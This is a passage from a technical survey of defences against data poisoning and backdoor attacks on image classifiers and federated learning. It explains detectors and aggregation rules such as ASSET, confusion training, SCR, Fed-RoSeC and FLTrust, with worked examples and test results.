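ASSET needs some clean examples, 1,000 in the main tests, but it doesn't need their labels. It trains a detector to have a low loss on the clean set and a high loss on the mixture:

minimise (average loss on the clean set) − (average loss on the mixture)

Training alternates between a step that lowers the loss on a batch of clean examples and a step that raises the loss on a batch from the mixture. The clean examples in the mixture resemble the clean set, so both steps affect them and largely cancel out. Only the second step has much effect on the poisoned examples. If each first step lowers the loss of clean examples by 0.5, and each second step raises the loss of every example in the mixture by 0.5, then after four rounds the loss of the clean examples is back where it started and the loss of the poisoned ones is 2.0 higher.

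ASSET can do this without labels because its loss is the variance of the classifier's scores, one per class. With three classes, scores of 4, 1 and 1 have a variance of 2, while scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of 0. The downward step therefore trains the detector to give every class a similar score on clean pictures. If the mixture has labels, the upward step uses the ordinary classification loss, which Pan and colleagues found to work faster.

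The two steps stop separating the examples when poison is rare. If 25 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a batch of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing one, so nearly every upward step acts only on clean examples. ASSET handles this with an inner loop that trains a small network to output 0 for the clean set and 1 for the mixture. This network is much like the classifier that positive-unlabelled learning trains to tell trusted examples from unmarked ones. The upward step then uses only the examples with unusually high outputs, so its batch has a high proportion of poisoned examples.

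ASSET also picks the cut-off automatically, so the defender doesn't have to choose β. It sets aside the half of the mixture with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the rest, and marks every example that lies extremely far from that distribution. This works as long as no more than half of the mixture is poisoned.

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks that poisoned between 0.05% and 10% of the images. ASSET caught 95.8% of the poison on average and 90.7% in the worst case, and wrongly marked 1.5% of clean images. It was the only one of eight detectors to stop Narcissus, catching 23 of the 25 poisoned images. After the defenders removed the marked images and retrained the model, no attack succeeded more than 10% of the time.

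Pan and colleagues justify the approach with a statistical theorem guaranteeing that a perfect detector exists when clean and poisoned examples never overlap. The hats show how this condition can fail, because a picture of a cat in a hat may be clean or poisoned. Unaltered pictures with wrong labels are another problem. All seven attacks changed the pictures themselves, and the inner network isn't given labels, so it can't distinguish an ordinary car labelled "bird" from any other car. A Southwest plane labelled "truck" would stand out only if the clean set had no such planes, and then a correctly labelled one would stand out too.

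Attackers who know ASSET's design can also evade much of its detection. Pan and colleagues gave an attacker the data, the clean set and the architecture of every network, and let the attacker add noise that lowered each poisoned image's loss under a trained detector. Detection fell from 99.5% to 60.6% for patch triggers and from 92.0% to 36.0% for Narcissus. After retraining, the patch attack succeeded 58% of the time. When the attacker guessed the architecture wrong, ASSET caught at least 83% of the poison in every attack, although in one case it also marked 47% of the clean images as poisoned.

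### Confusion training: breaking the ordinary link

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, introduced a detector that deliberately impairs a model's ability to classify images correctly. The defender gives wrong labels to some clean examples and trains the model on them together with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, which makes the link between images and their correct labels very hard to learn. The mislabeled examples contain no trigger, so the model still learns the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

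The training loss is

[loss on a mixture batch with its given labels + (λ − 1) · loss on a clean batch with random wrong labels] / λ

where λ is larger than 2. With λ = 10, for instance, the wrong labels have 90% of the influence. The defender draws new wrong labels at every step, because the network could otherwise memorise them. At the end, the detector marks an example as poisoned if the model still predicts its given label.

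For example, the data might include an ordinary image of a frog and an image of a patched car labelled "bird". Training on the mixture pushes the model to classify frogs as "frog", but the more heavily weighted clean batches keep giving frogs any label except "frog", so the model usually gets the frog wrong and the detector doesn't flag it. The clean batches also scramble the labels of cars, but they never contradict the link between the patch and "bird", so the model predicts "bird" and the detector flags the car.

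The full method runs several rounds. After each round, it drops some of the highest-loss examples, which are mostly clean, so the share of poisoned examples rises and the backdoor becomes easier to isolate. It also looks for likely target classes and marks examples only in those classes.

Qi and colleagues used 2,000 clean examples by default. These needed no human labels, because a model trained normally on the mix of clean and poisoned data can label them well enough. Against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, confusion training caught at least 96% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. On ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it caught at least 99.5% and wrongly flagged 0.1%, and it worked about as well on a malware dataset. With only 250 clean examples, it still caught at least 84% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but wrongly flagged up to 21% of the clean ones.

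Confusion training assumes that a model can still learn the backdoor after the ordinary link between images and their labels is gone. This assumption fails for Narcissus because its trigger imitates the target class, so scrambling the labels of that class also disrupts the trigger. In the ASSET tests, confusion training detected none of the Narcissus samples. Plain label flipping should cause a similar problem. If a car image with no trigger patch is labelled "bird", nothing connects it to that label once the clean batches have scrambled the labels of cars, so the model would predict "bird" only about one time in nine.

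Rare pictures would have the opposite problem. If the clean set contains no Southwest planes, nothing disturbs the link between the livery and "truck", so the detector could catch the attack. The link between the livery and "airplane" is also left undisturbed, so the detector might mark honest photographs too.

Confusion training is also sensitive to its settings. Qi and colleagues found it stable on two network architectures and prone to failure on two others, VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train. Pan and colleagues varied the number of images with a patch trigger among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and counted how many each detector missed:

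| Poisoned images | Missed by ASSET | Missed by confusion training | Missed by ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 500 | 17 | 0 | 32 |
| 2,500 | 13 | 20 | 365 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 16 | 4,590 |
| 25,000 | 4 | 25,000 | 1,944 |

They suggest that confusion training failed in the last row because its developers had tuned it on small amounts of poison. With a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, it already missed 3,659 of 10,000 poisoned images. This weakness matters for a defence set, which may well be at least 20% poisoned if an administrator has filled it with examples of expected attacks.

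### How newer detectors compare

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares confusion training with newer detectors, but does not include Meta-Sift or ASSET. The paper's detector, also called SCR, uses trusted, labeled examples, 30 per class by default. It first trains a classifier on the mixture and uses one of its later layers to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features. It then approximates each example's features with a weighted average of the features of trusted examples that have the same label, and keeps the difference.

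Suppose two trusted trucks have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new example labelled "truck" has features (0.7, 1.3). The closest weighted average of the trusted trucks is (0.2, 0.8), and subtracting it from the new example leaves (0.5, 0.5). A second example, at (1.3, 0.7), looks quite different, but subtracting its closest average, (0.8, 0.2), also leaves (0.5, 0.5). One such remainder may just come from an unusual truck, but many that point the same way suggest a common cause, such as a trigger.

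SCR measures this shared shift in every class and examines only the classes where it is far larger than usual. In those classes, it flags examples whose leftovers extend further in the shared direction than expected from the trusted examples' leftovers.

The comparison covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the average share of poisoned images each detector caught, followed by the share of clean images it flagged by mistake. AGPD is the activation-gradient detector from 2023. PSBD, from 2025, measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are randomly switched off. FLARE, also from 2025, compares activity across several layers and needs no clean data.

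| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |

Confusion training still does better on average than the three other rivals in this table, but its results vary widely by attack. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 82% of the poison in ten attacks and none in the other two. One of those two was Adap-Blend, an attack designed to hide from detectors that look for clusters. Qi and colleagues had caught 96% of Adap-Blend's poison with 2,000 clean examples and 93% with 250. Yang and colleagues used 300 clean examples and a higher poisoning rate, so the size of the clean set probably doesn't explain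 the difference. Confusion training is sensitive to its settings and may have needed retuning for the higher rate.

SCR's figures come from its developers, who could tune it for these tests. Even so, unlike a detector with a fixed β, SCR can mark no images at all, which is a property a defence set badly needs. On the unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, it found no suspicious class and removed no images. This depends on the comparison between classes. When Yang and colleagues removed that comparison, SCR marked between 47% and 63% of clean images.

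When poison is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can mark more clean images than poisoned ones. If 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, a detector that catches all 500 and has a 2% false-alarm rate also marks 990 clean images. A company cleaning a large training set can spare those images, but a server that uses the marked images to judge clients would be judging them mostly on clean data.

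The comparison between classes also assumes that the attacker has a single target label. With many targets, many classes would shift and none would stand out, and Yang and colleagues leave that case to future work. Detectors may also work less well when some classes have more samples than others. *RPP* (2026) criticises existing defences for assuming balanced training sets and proposes a detector with certified guarantees that is meant to work on unbalanced data as well. An administrator who collects extra pictures of one expected target creates this kind of imbalance.

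The Southwest attack uses unaltered photographs with wrong labels, which none of the twelve attacks in the SCR tests did. SCR should in principle handle such photographs better than ASSET, because it compares each example with trusted examples of the same label, and planes labelled "truck" would all differ from trusted trucks in a similar direction. But SCR would need enough of these planes to detect that direction. The smallest attack in the tests had 50 poisoned images in a class of 500, and a defence set may hold only a handful. If the trusted examples included no Southwest planes, correctly labelled ones could also share a direction within the "airplane" class, and SCR might flag them by mistake.

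## Checking examples that stay on the clients' devices

The detectors described so far have to read the examples they score, so a check on clients' data has to run on their devices. Honest clients have good reason to run it, since some of their labels may be wrong by accident or because someone altered them.

### Finding wrong labels by their loss

*Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils* (Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, 2026) presents Fed-RoSeC, a check of this kind for phones that jointly train an Android malware detector. Each client holds a set of apps labelled "malware" or "harmless". Owners sometimes mislabel apps, for instance when a harmless one crashes so often that it seems malicious. Attackers may also set up many fake clients, known as Sybils, and flip every label on them so that the global model lets their malware through.

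A client under suspicion computes the global model's loss for each of its apps and fits two bell curves to the results, one for the low losses expected of correct labels and one for the high losses expected of wrong ones. The chance that an app with loss ℓ has a wrong label is then

P(wrong label given ℓ) = π · N_high(ℓ) / [π · N_high(ℓ) + (1 − π) · N_low(ℓ)]

N_high and N_low are the heights of the two curves at ℓ, and π is now the share of the client's apps that belong to the high-loss curve. When this chance is at least 95%, the client replaces the app's label with the global model's prediction.

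For example, a client might have 1,000 apps, 200 of them wrongly labelled. The low curve is centred on a loss of 0.2 and the high curve on 2.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of a wrong label reaches 95% at a loss of 1.74. About 164 of the 200 wrong labels lie above that threshold, along with roughly one of the 800 correct ones. An app exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of being correctly labelled. Augello and colleagues call this 5% a false positive rate, but the false positive rate in this example is 0.1%, the share of correctly labelled apps that the client wrongly relabels.

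The client then estimates how many wrong labels remain and rejoins the training if the number is low enough. The server retrains the global model, and the remaining suspicious clients repeat the check. Some clients never pass, for example because an attacker flipped all their labels. In that case, both bell curves describe wrong labels, and the client relabels only the worst of them. At the end, the clients that never passed replace all their labels with the global model's predictions, and all clients take part in a last phase of ordinary federated averaging.

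This gives the global model a lot of influence over the labels of rare data. If one owner correctly labels an app as a new kind of malware but the global model classifies it as harmless, the app has a high loss and the check may replace the correct label with a wrong one. Conversely, if the global model has already learned a backdoor, the poisoned examples have low losses and pass the check.

### Choosing the clients that train the reference model

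Relabelling works only if the global model is mostly right, so the server first chooses which clients should train it. After all clients have taken part in a few rounds, the server measures the distance between every pair of clients' latest models, adjusted for the directions of their updates. It then groups clients that have similar distances to the others, making ten groups when there are 100 clients. It scores each group by its average distance from the clients outside the group and sorts the groups into three bands by score. Clients with accidental errors should fall in the middle band, with honest clients at one end and attackers at the other.

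The server can't determine from the scores alone whether the low-scoring or high-scoring clients are honest, since the attackers may be in the majority. Augello and colleagues rely on the observation that honest clients' updates vary more than those of clients that all flip their labels. The server treats the low-scoring band as honest if the distances between clients include few extreme values, and the high-scoring band if they include many.

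This rule chose the high-scoring band in about 71% of the experiments. When Augello and colleagues made the server choose that band every time, Fed-RoSeC did worse than in any other variant they tested, especially when many labels were wrong. A wrong choice makes the defence harmful, because attackers then train the model that honest clients use to correct their labels.

The tests used 78,137 apps, described by 200 features such as the permissions they request. The clients trained on apps released before 2016, and the researchers tested the model on later ones. In each round, 20 of the 100 clients were active. The table compares Fed-RoSeC with FedCorr, an earlier relabelling method designed for accidental errors.

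| Attackers | Clients with accidental errors | Wrong labels at the start | Wrong labels after Fed-RoSeC | Wrong labels after FedCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10%, with 90% of labels wrong | 20% | under 10% | slightly more than with Fed-RoSeC |
| 40% | 30%, with 50% of labels wrong | 55% | under 10% | more than at the start |
| 70% | 10%, with 60% of labels wrong | 76% | under 10% | more than at the start |

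FedCorr fails once most labels are wrong because it follows the majority. When few labels were wrong, FedCorr and Fed-RoSeC detected malware about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to clients with suspiciously similar updates, matched Fed-RoSeC when 80% of labels were wrong but was the worst method at low and moderate error rates.

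### Why a local check cannot bind an attacker

The share of wrong labels in the last row of the table fell below 10% only because the attackers' clients also ran the correction. If those clients, 70% of the total, had kept their flipped labels, about 70% of all labels would still have been wrong. Augello and colleagues assume that attackers can flip labels and create fake clients but can't otherwise alter what their clients send.

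A Byzantine client can skip the relabelling, as it can any other local check. Fed-RoSeC readmits clients based on their own estimates and includes every client in its last phase, so a client that skipped relabelling would rejoin training with its flipped labels unchanged. Secure hardware on the phone could solve this by proving that the client ran the prescribed program, but few clients in a large federation may have it.

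The main question for honest clients is whether they have enough data to check their own examples. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025) propose a check that relies on those examples. The client splits its data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts, so that every example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. For each class, the client takes the examples with that label and averages the probability that these predictions give the class. If the average for "bird" is 0.7 and a picture labelled "truck" gets 0.8 for "bird", the client treats the picture as mislabelled and drops it instead of relabelling it.

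Ovi and Gangopadhyay reported over 85% accuracy in finding mislabelled images and sounds. They also found that the check stops preventing the attack when too many labels are wrong, and added a server-side method that clusters the neuron activity of clients' models to look for poisoned clients. The check can also miss consistent errors. If every Southwest plane on a phone is labelled "truck", a model trained on four parts of the data learns to expect the same label in the fifth.

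The check also needs a fair amount of data. A phone with 30 photographs in ten classes would train each model on 24 of them, or two or three per class.

### Pooling evidence from many small clients

In *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Yu and Fang (2026) consider clients that each have too few examples to find poison alone but have plenty together. They assume pure data poisoning, so every client computes honestly on whatever data it has. They look for clients with poisoned data rather than individual poisoned examples.

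The server first trains a discriminator, a model that makes the clients' datasets look as different from one another as possible. It uses the discriminator to set the client weights, then trains the global model with those weights fixed.

The idea comes from a measure called H-divergence. Let H be a class of models that answer yes or no, such as all the possible settings of one neural network. The H-divergence between two datasets D and D′ is usually

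d_H(D, D′) = 2 · max over h in H of |P_D(h(x) = yes) − P_D′(h(x) = yes)|

If the model in H that best distinguishes the two datasets classifies 70% of one and 20% of the other as positive, the divergence is 1.0. The divergence is zero if no model in H can distinguish them.

In this form the measure can't reveal flipped labels, because flipping a label leaves the photograph unchanged. The same is true of a related measure in *Federated Robustness Propagation* (2021), which uses images without their labels and considers how pairs of models disagree on them. Yu and Fang's discriminator therefore takes labels into account. According to the Paper Notes summary of *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, the server chooses one or more labels along with the discriminator. Let Fᵢ be the share of client i's examples that carry a chosen label and get the answer yes. The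 server looks for the combination that maximises

V = Σᵢ wᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄)², where F̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ Fᵢ

Here wᵢ is the client weight. If honest clients draw their data from the same source, their values of Fᵢ should be close together for any discriminator, so a large variance should come mostly from poisoned clients.

### Scoring four clients

Suppose four clients each have ten photographs of cars and birds, and client D has labelled six of its car photographs "bird". Each client starts with a weight of 0.25, and the chosen label is "bird". One possible discriminator outputs yes for photographs that look like cars, and another for dark photographs.

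| Client | F for car-like pictures | Squared distance from the mean | Divided by the largest | F for dark pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.3 |

The variance is 0.055 for car-like pictures and 0.0025 for dark ones, so training favours the discriminator that recognises cars. Client D accounts for 73% of the variance for car-like pictures.

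The server can train the discriminator without seeing a photograph. As Yu and Fang describe it, each client returns its own value of Fᵢ and the corresponding gradient, ∇Fᵢ. Differentiating V gives

∇V = 2 Σᵢ wᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄) · ∇Fᵢ

The multipliers for A, B, C and D are −0.05, −0.10, −0.05 and +0.20. A training step that increases V tends to make the discriminator output yes more often on D's data and less often on the other clients' data. In practice the discriminator has to output a smoother value than yes or no, such as a probability, to give a useful gradient. The server also needs each client's Fᵢ separately, which secure aggregation would hide.

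After each pass, the server raises each client's score in proportion to its deviation, as in the fourth column, and removes any client whose score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 and the discriminator doesn't change, the server removes D after two passes, when D's score is 2.0 and B's is 0.5. The server divides D's weight equally among the other three clients, and the variance for car-like pictures falls to 0.0022. The server then trains the discriminator again, in case the clients still differ in some other way.

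Let α be the share of clients with poisoned data and m the number of clients. According to the Paper Notes summary, the passes continue until fewer than (1 − 2α)m clients remain. With 200 honest and 50 poisoned clients, α is 0.2 and the server stops when fewer than 150 are left. Even if it removes all the poisoned clients, it also removes at least 51 honest ones, probably those with the most unusual data. The defender has to supply α, much as they have to supply β for a detector with a fixed marking rate.

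The guarantee covers values of α up to one third. At that limit, a third of all clients are poisoned and the procedure stops when a third remain, so the remaining clients could in principle all be poisoned. A cap on each weight also prevents the server from relying on just a few clients.

The server then trains the global model to minimise Σᵢ wᵢEᵢ(θ), where Eᵢ(θ) is the error of the model with parameters θ on client i's data. This is federated averaging with different weights, and the server doesn't need to search for outliers in each round. A dishonest client can defeat the scheme by using a clean dataset to answer the discriminator's queries, getting a normal weight, and then training on a poisoned dataset.

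### How much error remains

Yu and Fang measure the damage by the attack loss, the increase in the global model's error caused by the attack. When all honest clients draw from the same distribution and each has n examples, they prove that the attack loss is at most of the order of

√(1/n) + √(d/(mn))

up to logarithmic factors. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the model is: it is the largest number of examples that models of this kind can label in every possible way. With more clients the second term shrinks towards zero, but √(1/n) stays the same.

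No other method can avoid this dependence on n. The lower bound on the worst-case attack loss, in the form given by the Paper Notes summary, is

α / (2(1 − α)√n)

For α = 0.2 this is 2.3 percentage points with 30 examples per client and 1.1 points with 120, however many clients there are.

A standard argument leads to the same formula. Suppose blurred photographs are slightly more often birds in one possible world and slightly more often cars in another. In each world the shares of the two labels differ by ε, so a model that gives the answer for the wrong world makes ε more errors per photograph than necessary. For a client with n photographs, the distributions of possible datasets in the two worlds differ by at most ε√n. If that difference is no more than α/(1 − α), attackers can hide it by supplying datasets that are more common in the other world. The mix of clients is then the same in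 both worlds, so the server cannot distinguish them. In at least one world it will give the wrong answer at least half the time, which adds an average of at least ε/2 errors per photograph. Setting ε√n equal to α/(1 − α) gives the bound.

Yu and Fang call their method near optimal because its upper and lower bounds both fall as 1/√n when the number of clients, n, is very large. But only the lower bound shrinks as attackers become rarer. Ignoring constants, the upper bound with n = 30 is at least 0.18, which is eight times the lower bound when α = 0.2 and about 200 times when α = 0.01.

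Large models weaken the guarantee too. Yu and Fang describe the method as "theoretically insensitive to model dimension", but this holds only as the number of clients approaches infinity, because the VC dimension d usually grows with the number of parameters. The theorem also requires n > 1 + d/m. For m = 250 clients with n = 30 examples each, d must be below 7,250, which probably excludes most neural networks used for photographs.

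In theory, methods that compare gradients work less well on large models. The Paper Notes summary gives their error bounds as √(s/n) + √(p/(mn)), where p is the number of parameters. For the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all clients' gradients, s is the spread of the gradients summed over all parameters. It can therefore grow with the model, and adding clients doesn't reduce the √(s/n) term. Yu and Fang plot an example in which a poisoned client is hard to distinguish by its gradient but clearly separated in the discriminator's output.

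### Heterogeneous clients and rare attacks

Honest clients with different kinds of data also produce variance. Yu and Fang model this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw a random mix of classes for each client. When its concentration parameter γ is large, every client has nearly the same mix, and when it is small, a few classes may dominate each client's data. The differences between clients shrink roughly like 1/√γ, and this quantity is an extra term in both the upper and the lower bound. Ignoring constants, it adds about 0.1 at γ = 100 and about 1 at γ = 1, where the upper bound becomes uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Collecting more examples per client doesn't reduce this term.

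When clients' data differ widely, it may be better not to filter at all. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) shows that plain averaging achieves the best possible order of error against label poisoning when client data differ enough. Suppose six honest clients send an update of 0, three honest clients send 2, and one poisoned client sends −1. The honest average is 0.67. Averaging all ten updates gives 0.5, while the median, a common robust rule, gives 0 because it ignores the three unusual honest clients. The comparison would change if the attacker could send any number, but an attacker who can only change labels has limited influence on the average.

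Rare attacks are hard for the discriminator to detect even if the honest clients are all alike. Suppose 1% of clients hold 30 pictures each, half of them Southwest planes labelled "truck". A discriminator that flags only these planes produces a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025. But one that flags an arbitrary half of all ordinary pictures produces about 0.5²/30 ≈ 0.0083 by chance, since each client has only 30 pictures. Maximising the variance then favours the harmless difference, and honest clients get the high scores. If 20% of clients held such planes, the attack would produce a variance of 0.04 and stand out.

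Because a backdoor may barely affect ordinary accuracy, Yu and Fang also bound the effective poison rate. This is roughly the H-divergence between clean data and the single dataset that, if given to every client, would have produced the same global model. The upper bound has the same form as the one on attack loss, so it is about 0.18 for n = 30 even with unlimited clients. In the Southwest example, only 0.5% of all the data is poisoned, which is a divergence of at most 0.01 before any defence, so the bound is too loose to guarantee any protection against an attack this small.

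### Tests on digits and photographs

Yu and Fang tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, with both flipped labels and backdoors. They compared it with Krum, the geometric median and iterative filtering, which repeatedly removes clients whose gradients are far from the rest.

In one set of tests, 200 honest and 50 poisoned clients drew their data from the same distribution, with 30 to 120 examples each. The discriminator method had higher accuracy on clean test data and lower accuracy on the attacker's labels than the three other methods, and its advantage was largest when clients had the fewest examples. In another set, clients had 30 examples each and the poison ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The ratio is presumably the share of poisoned examples on each poisoned client, since a share of poisoned clients that high would far exceed the theoretical limit.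 The discriminator method again did better on both measures.

The discriminator also outperformed the three rival methods with heterogeneous clients at γ = 1, where the theory gives no useful guarantee. This suggests that the bounds are loose for simple attacks such as label flipping, although a more sophisticated attack might bring the results closer to them. None of the rival methods uses trusted examples, so the tests don't show how the discriminator would compare with a method that keeps a few on the server.

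## Computing client weights

Federated averaging weights each client by the number of examples the client claims to hold, which doesn't show whether those examples are clean. A server can set better weights by comparing each client's update with one the server computed itself, or by comparing how well the global model fits each client's data.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset, 100 examples by default, and have it train on them in every round as if it were a client. The result is the server's own update, g₀. The server then processes each client's update gᵢ as follows:

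1. Compute the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
2. Replace a negative cosine with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
3. Stretch or shrink gᵢ to the length of g₀.
4. Average the rescaled updates, giving each client a weight equal to its trust score divided by the sum of all the scores.

For example, take a model with two parameters and suppose the server's own update is (1, 0):

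| Client | Update | Length | Cosine | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.57 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B (honest) | (1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.43 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| C (attacker) | (−8, 6) | 10 | −0.8 | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The new global update is (0.71, 0). A plain average of the three updates would have been (−2.0, 1.7), which moves the first parameter the wrong way.

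Whatever the attackers send, the combined update cannot be longer than the server's own update or point against it. The formula ignores dataset size, so clients gain nothing by exaggerating theirs.

If negative cosines weren't clipped to zero, C's score of −0.8 would reverse C's update and reduce the sum of the scores from 1.4 to 0.6. The global update would be (2.7, −0.8), almost three times as long as the server's. In Cao and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the full method's error rate stayed at 5% or 6%. Without clipping, the error rate was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. Leaving out the rescaling did little harm except when attackers multiplied their updates by the number of clients, which raised the error rate to 94%.

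In the main tests, which covered six datasets, the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an error rate of 16% without an attack. FLTrust had 18% without an attack and at most 20% under any of five attacks. Under the same attacks, the error rate reached 82% for the median and 72% for the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. One of the five attacks, a trigger backdoor, succeeded 100% of the time against plain averaging, 96% against both the trimmed mean and the median, 7% against Krum and 2% against FLTrust.

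Another of the five attacks was designed for FLTrust. The attackers knew every honest update and the server's own, and searched for the directions that would distort the global update most. An update that points against the server's gets no weight, but many attackers with low scores can outweigh a few honest clients with high ones. Eight attackers with a cosine of 0.3 each have a combined score of 2.4, against 1.6 for two honest clients with a cosine of 0.8 each, so the attackers hold 60% of the weight. In the tests, FLTrust withstood this attack until 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

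Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of attackers. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which isn't true of neural networks, and that the server's and clients' data come from the same distribution. For d parameters and N clean examples, the bound scales as √(d/N), the same rate as the error from the clean data alone, so the theorem doesn't show that the clients contribute anything. The evidence that they do comes from the experiments, where a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21% on the handwritten digits.

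A backdoor doesn't have to point against the server's update. B in the table could be an attacker who moves the first parameter in the same direction as the server's update and uses the second to plant the backdoor, and it would still have a cosine of 0.6 and a weight of 0.43. The server's update doesn't change the second parameter, so it can't reveal that B's change there is malicious. The same problem arises when a clean set contains no Southwest planes. FLTrust's success in these tests was against a backdoor that used a trigger and greatly enlarged updates, and it may not carry over to an edge-case attack with updates of ordinary length.

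### What a biased clean set does

If the clean set is not typical of the clients' data, the server compares every client with the wrong direction. Suppose a biased set changed the server's update in the example from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The cosines would become 0.6 for A, −0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, so the server would discard B, which is honest, and give the attacker half the weight.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect by drawing a growing share of the 100 clean examples from a single class. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing at random gives 90%:

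| Share of clean set from one class | No attack | Flipped labels | Attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 24% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The method tolerates a moderate bias. At 60%, accuracy without an attack has barely changed, but the designed attack already does great damage, so testing only for accuracy without an attack would not reveal the weakness. At 80%, the other nine classes have about two examples each, and training fails even without an attacker.

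A clean set is more likely to lack whole classes than to contain 80 pictures of the same thing. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests a clean set that lacks three classes. Its method, BR-DRAG, keeps the part of each update that agrees with the server's direction instead of scaling the whole update by a trust score. BR-DRAG also lost accuracy, because the server's direction was wrong for the missing classes, but it did better than FLTrust. *FedIDM* (2026) also reports that FLTrust can perform worse when the clean set differs from the overall distribution.

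Even a representative clean set is a poor guide if the clients differ greatly, since an honest client with unusual data will not match it. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) therefore computes trust scores separately within local groups of similar clients and then combines the groups. On CIFAR-10, this improved on FLTrust by more than 50% under two attacks. The method relies on the clients in each group being alike.

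Poisoning in the clean set is a worse problem than bias, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not be robust to it. They suggest that employees write and label the examples themselves, which is practical when only 100 are needed.

### Weighting clients by their losses

A server without any trusted data can ask each client how well the global model fits its examples. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, choose the model and the client weights together so as to minimise

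Σᵢ αᵢLᵢ + (λ/2) · Σᵢ αᵢ²/mᵢ

Here αᵢ is the weight of client i, Lᵢ is the global model's average loss on that client's data, and mᵢ is the number of examples the client holds. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

The first sum is smallest when the client with the lowest loss has all the weight. The second sum penalises this because a model trained on few examples generalises badly. With three clients of 1,000 examples each, Σαᵢ²/mᵢ is 1/3,000 when the weights are equal and 1/1,000 when one client has all the weight, so it acts like one divided by the number of examples in use. λ determines how much the second sum counts.

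For a fixed model and clients of equal size m, the best weights follow from a short argument. Moving a little weight from one client to another changes the objective by the difference between their values of Lᵢ + (λ/m)αᵢ. At the minimum no such move can help, so this quantity must be the same for all clients that have any weight. Call the common value ν. Then

αᵢ = (ν − Lᵢ) / (λ/m) if Lᵢ is below ν, and αᵢ = 0 otherwise

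The value of ν has to make the weights sum to one. If p clients have positive weight and their average loss is L̄, then ν = L̄ + (λ/m)/p, and so

αᵢ = 1/p + (L̄ − Lᵢ) / (λ/m)

Each of these clients starts with an equal share of the weight, which increases the further its loss is below the group's average and decreases the further its loss is above it.

Suppose three clients have losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0, and λ/m = 1. With all three included, the average loss is 0.97 and the third client's weight would be 0.33 − 1.03 = −0.70. A weight can't be negative, so the third client gets a weight of zero. The average loss of the other two is 0.45, and their weights are 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 and 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The cut-off ν is 0.95, so any client with a higher loss would have no influence.

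| λ/m | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

If λ is too small, the model learns from a single client and ignores the second honest one, while too large a λ brings the weights close to those of federated averaging. Li and colleagues recommend no universal value, but in their tests with corrupted data they set λ to the total number of examples. For three equal clients that means λ/m = 3, which gives a cut-off of 1.95 and only just excludes the third client here.

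In each round, the selected clients measure the global model's loss on their data, train the model, and return the loss and the new model. The server averages the models using the current client weights, then recalculates those weights from the losses. To save communication, it uses the last reported loss for clients it didn't select.

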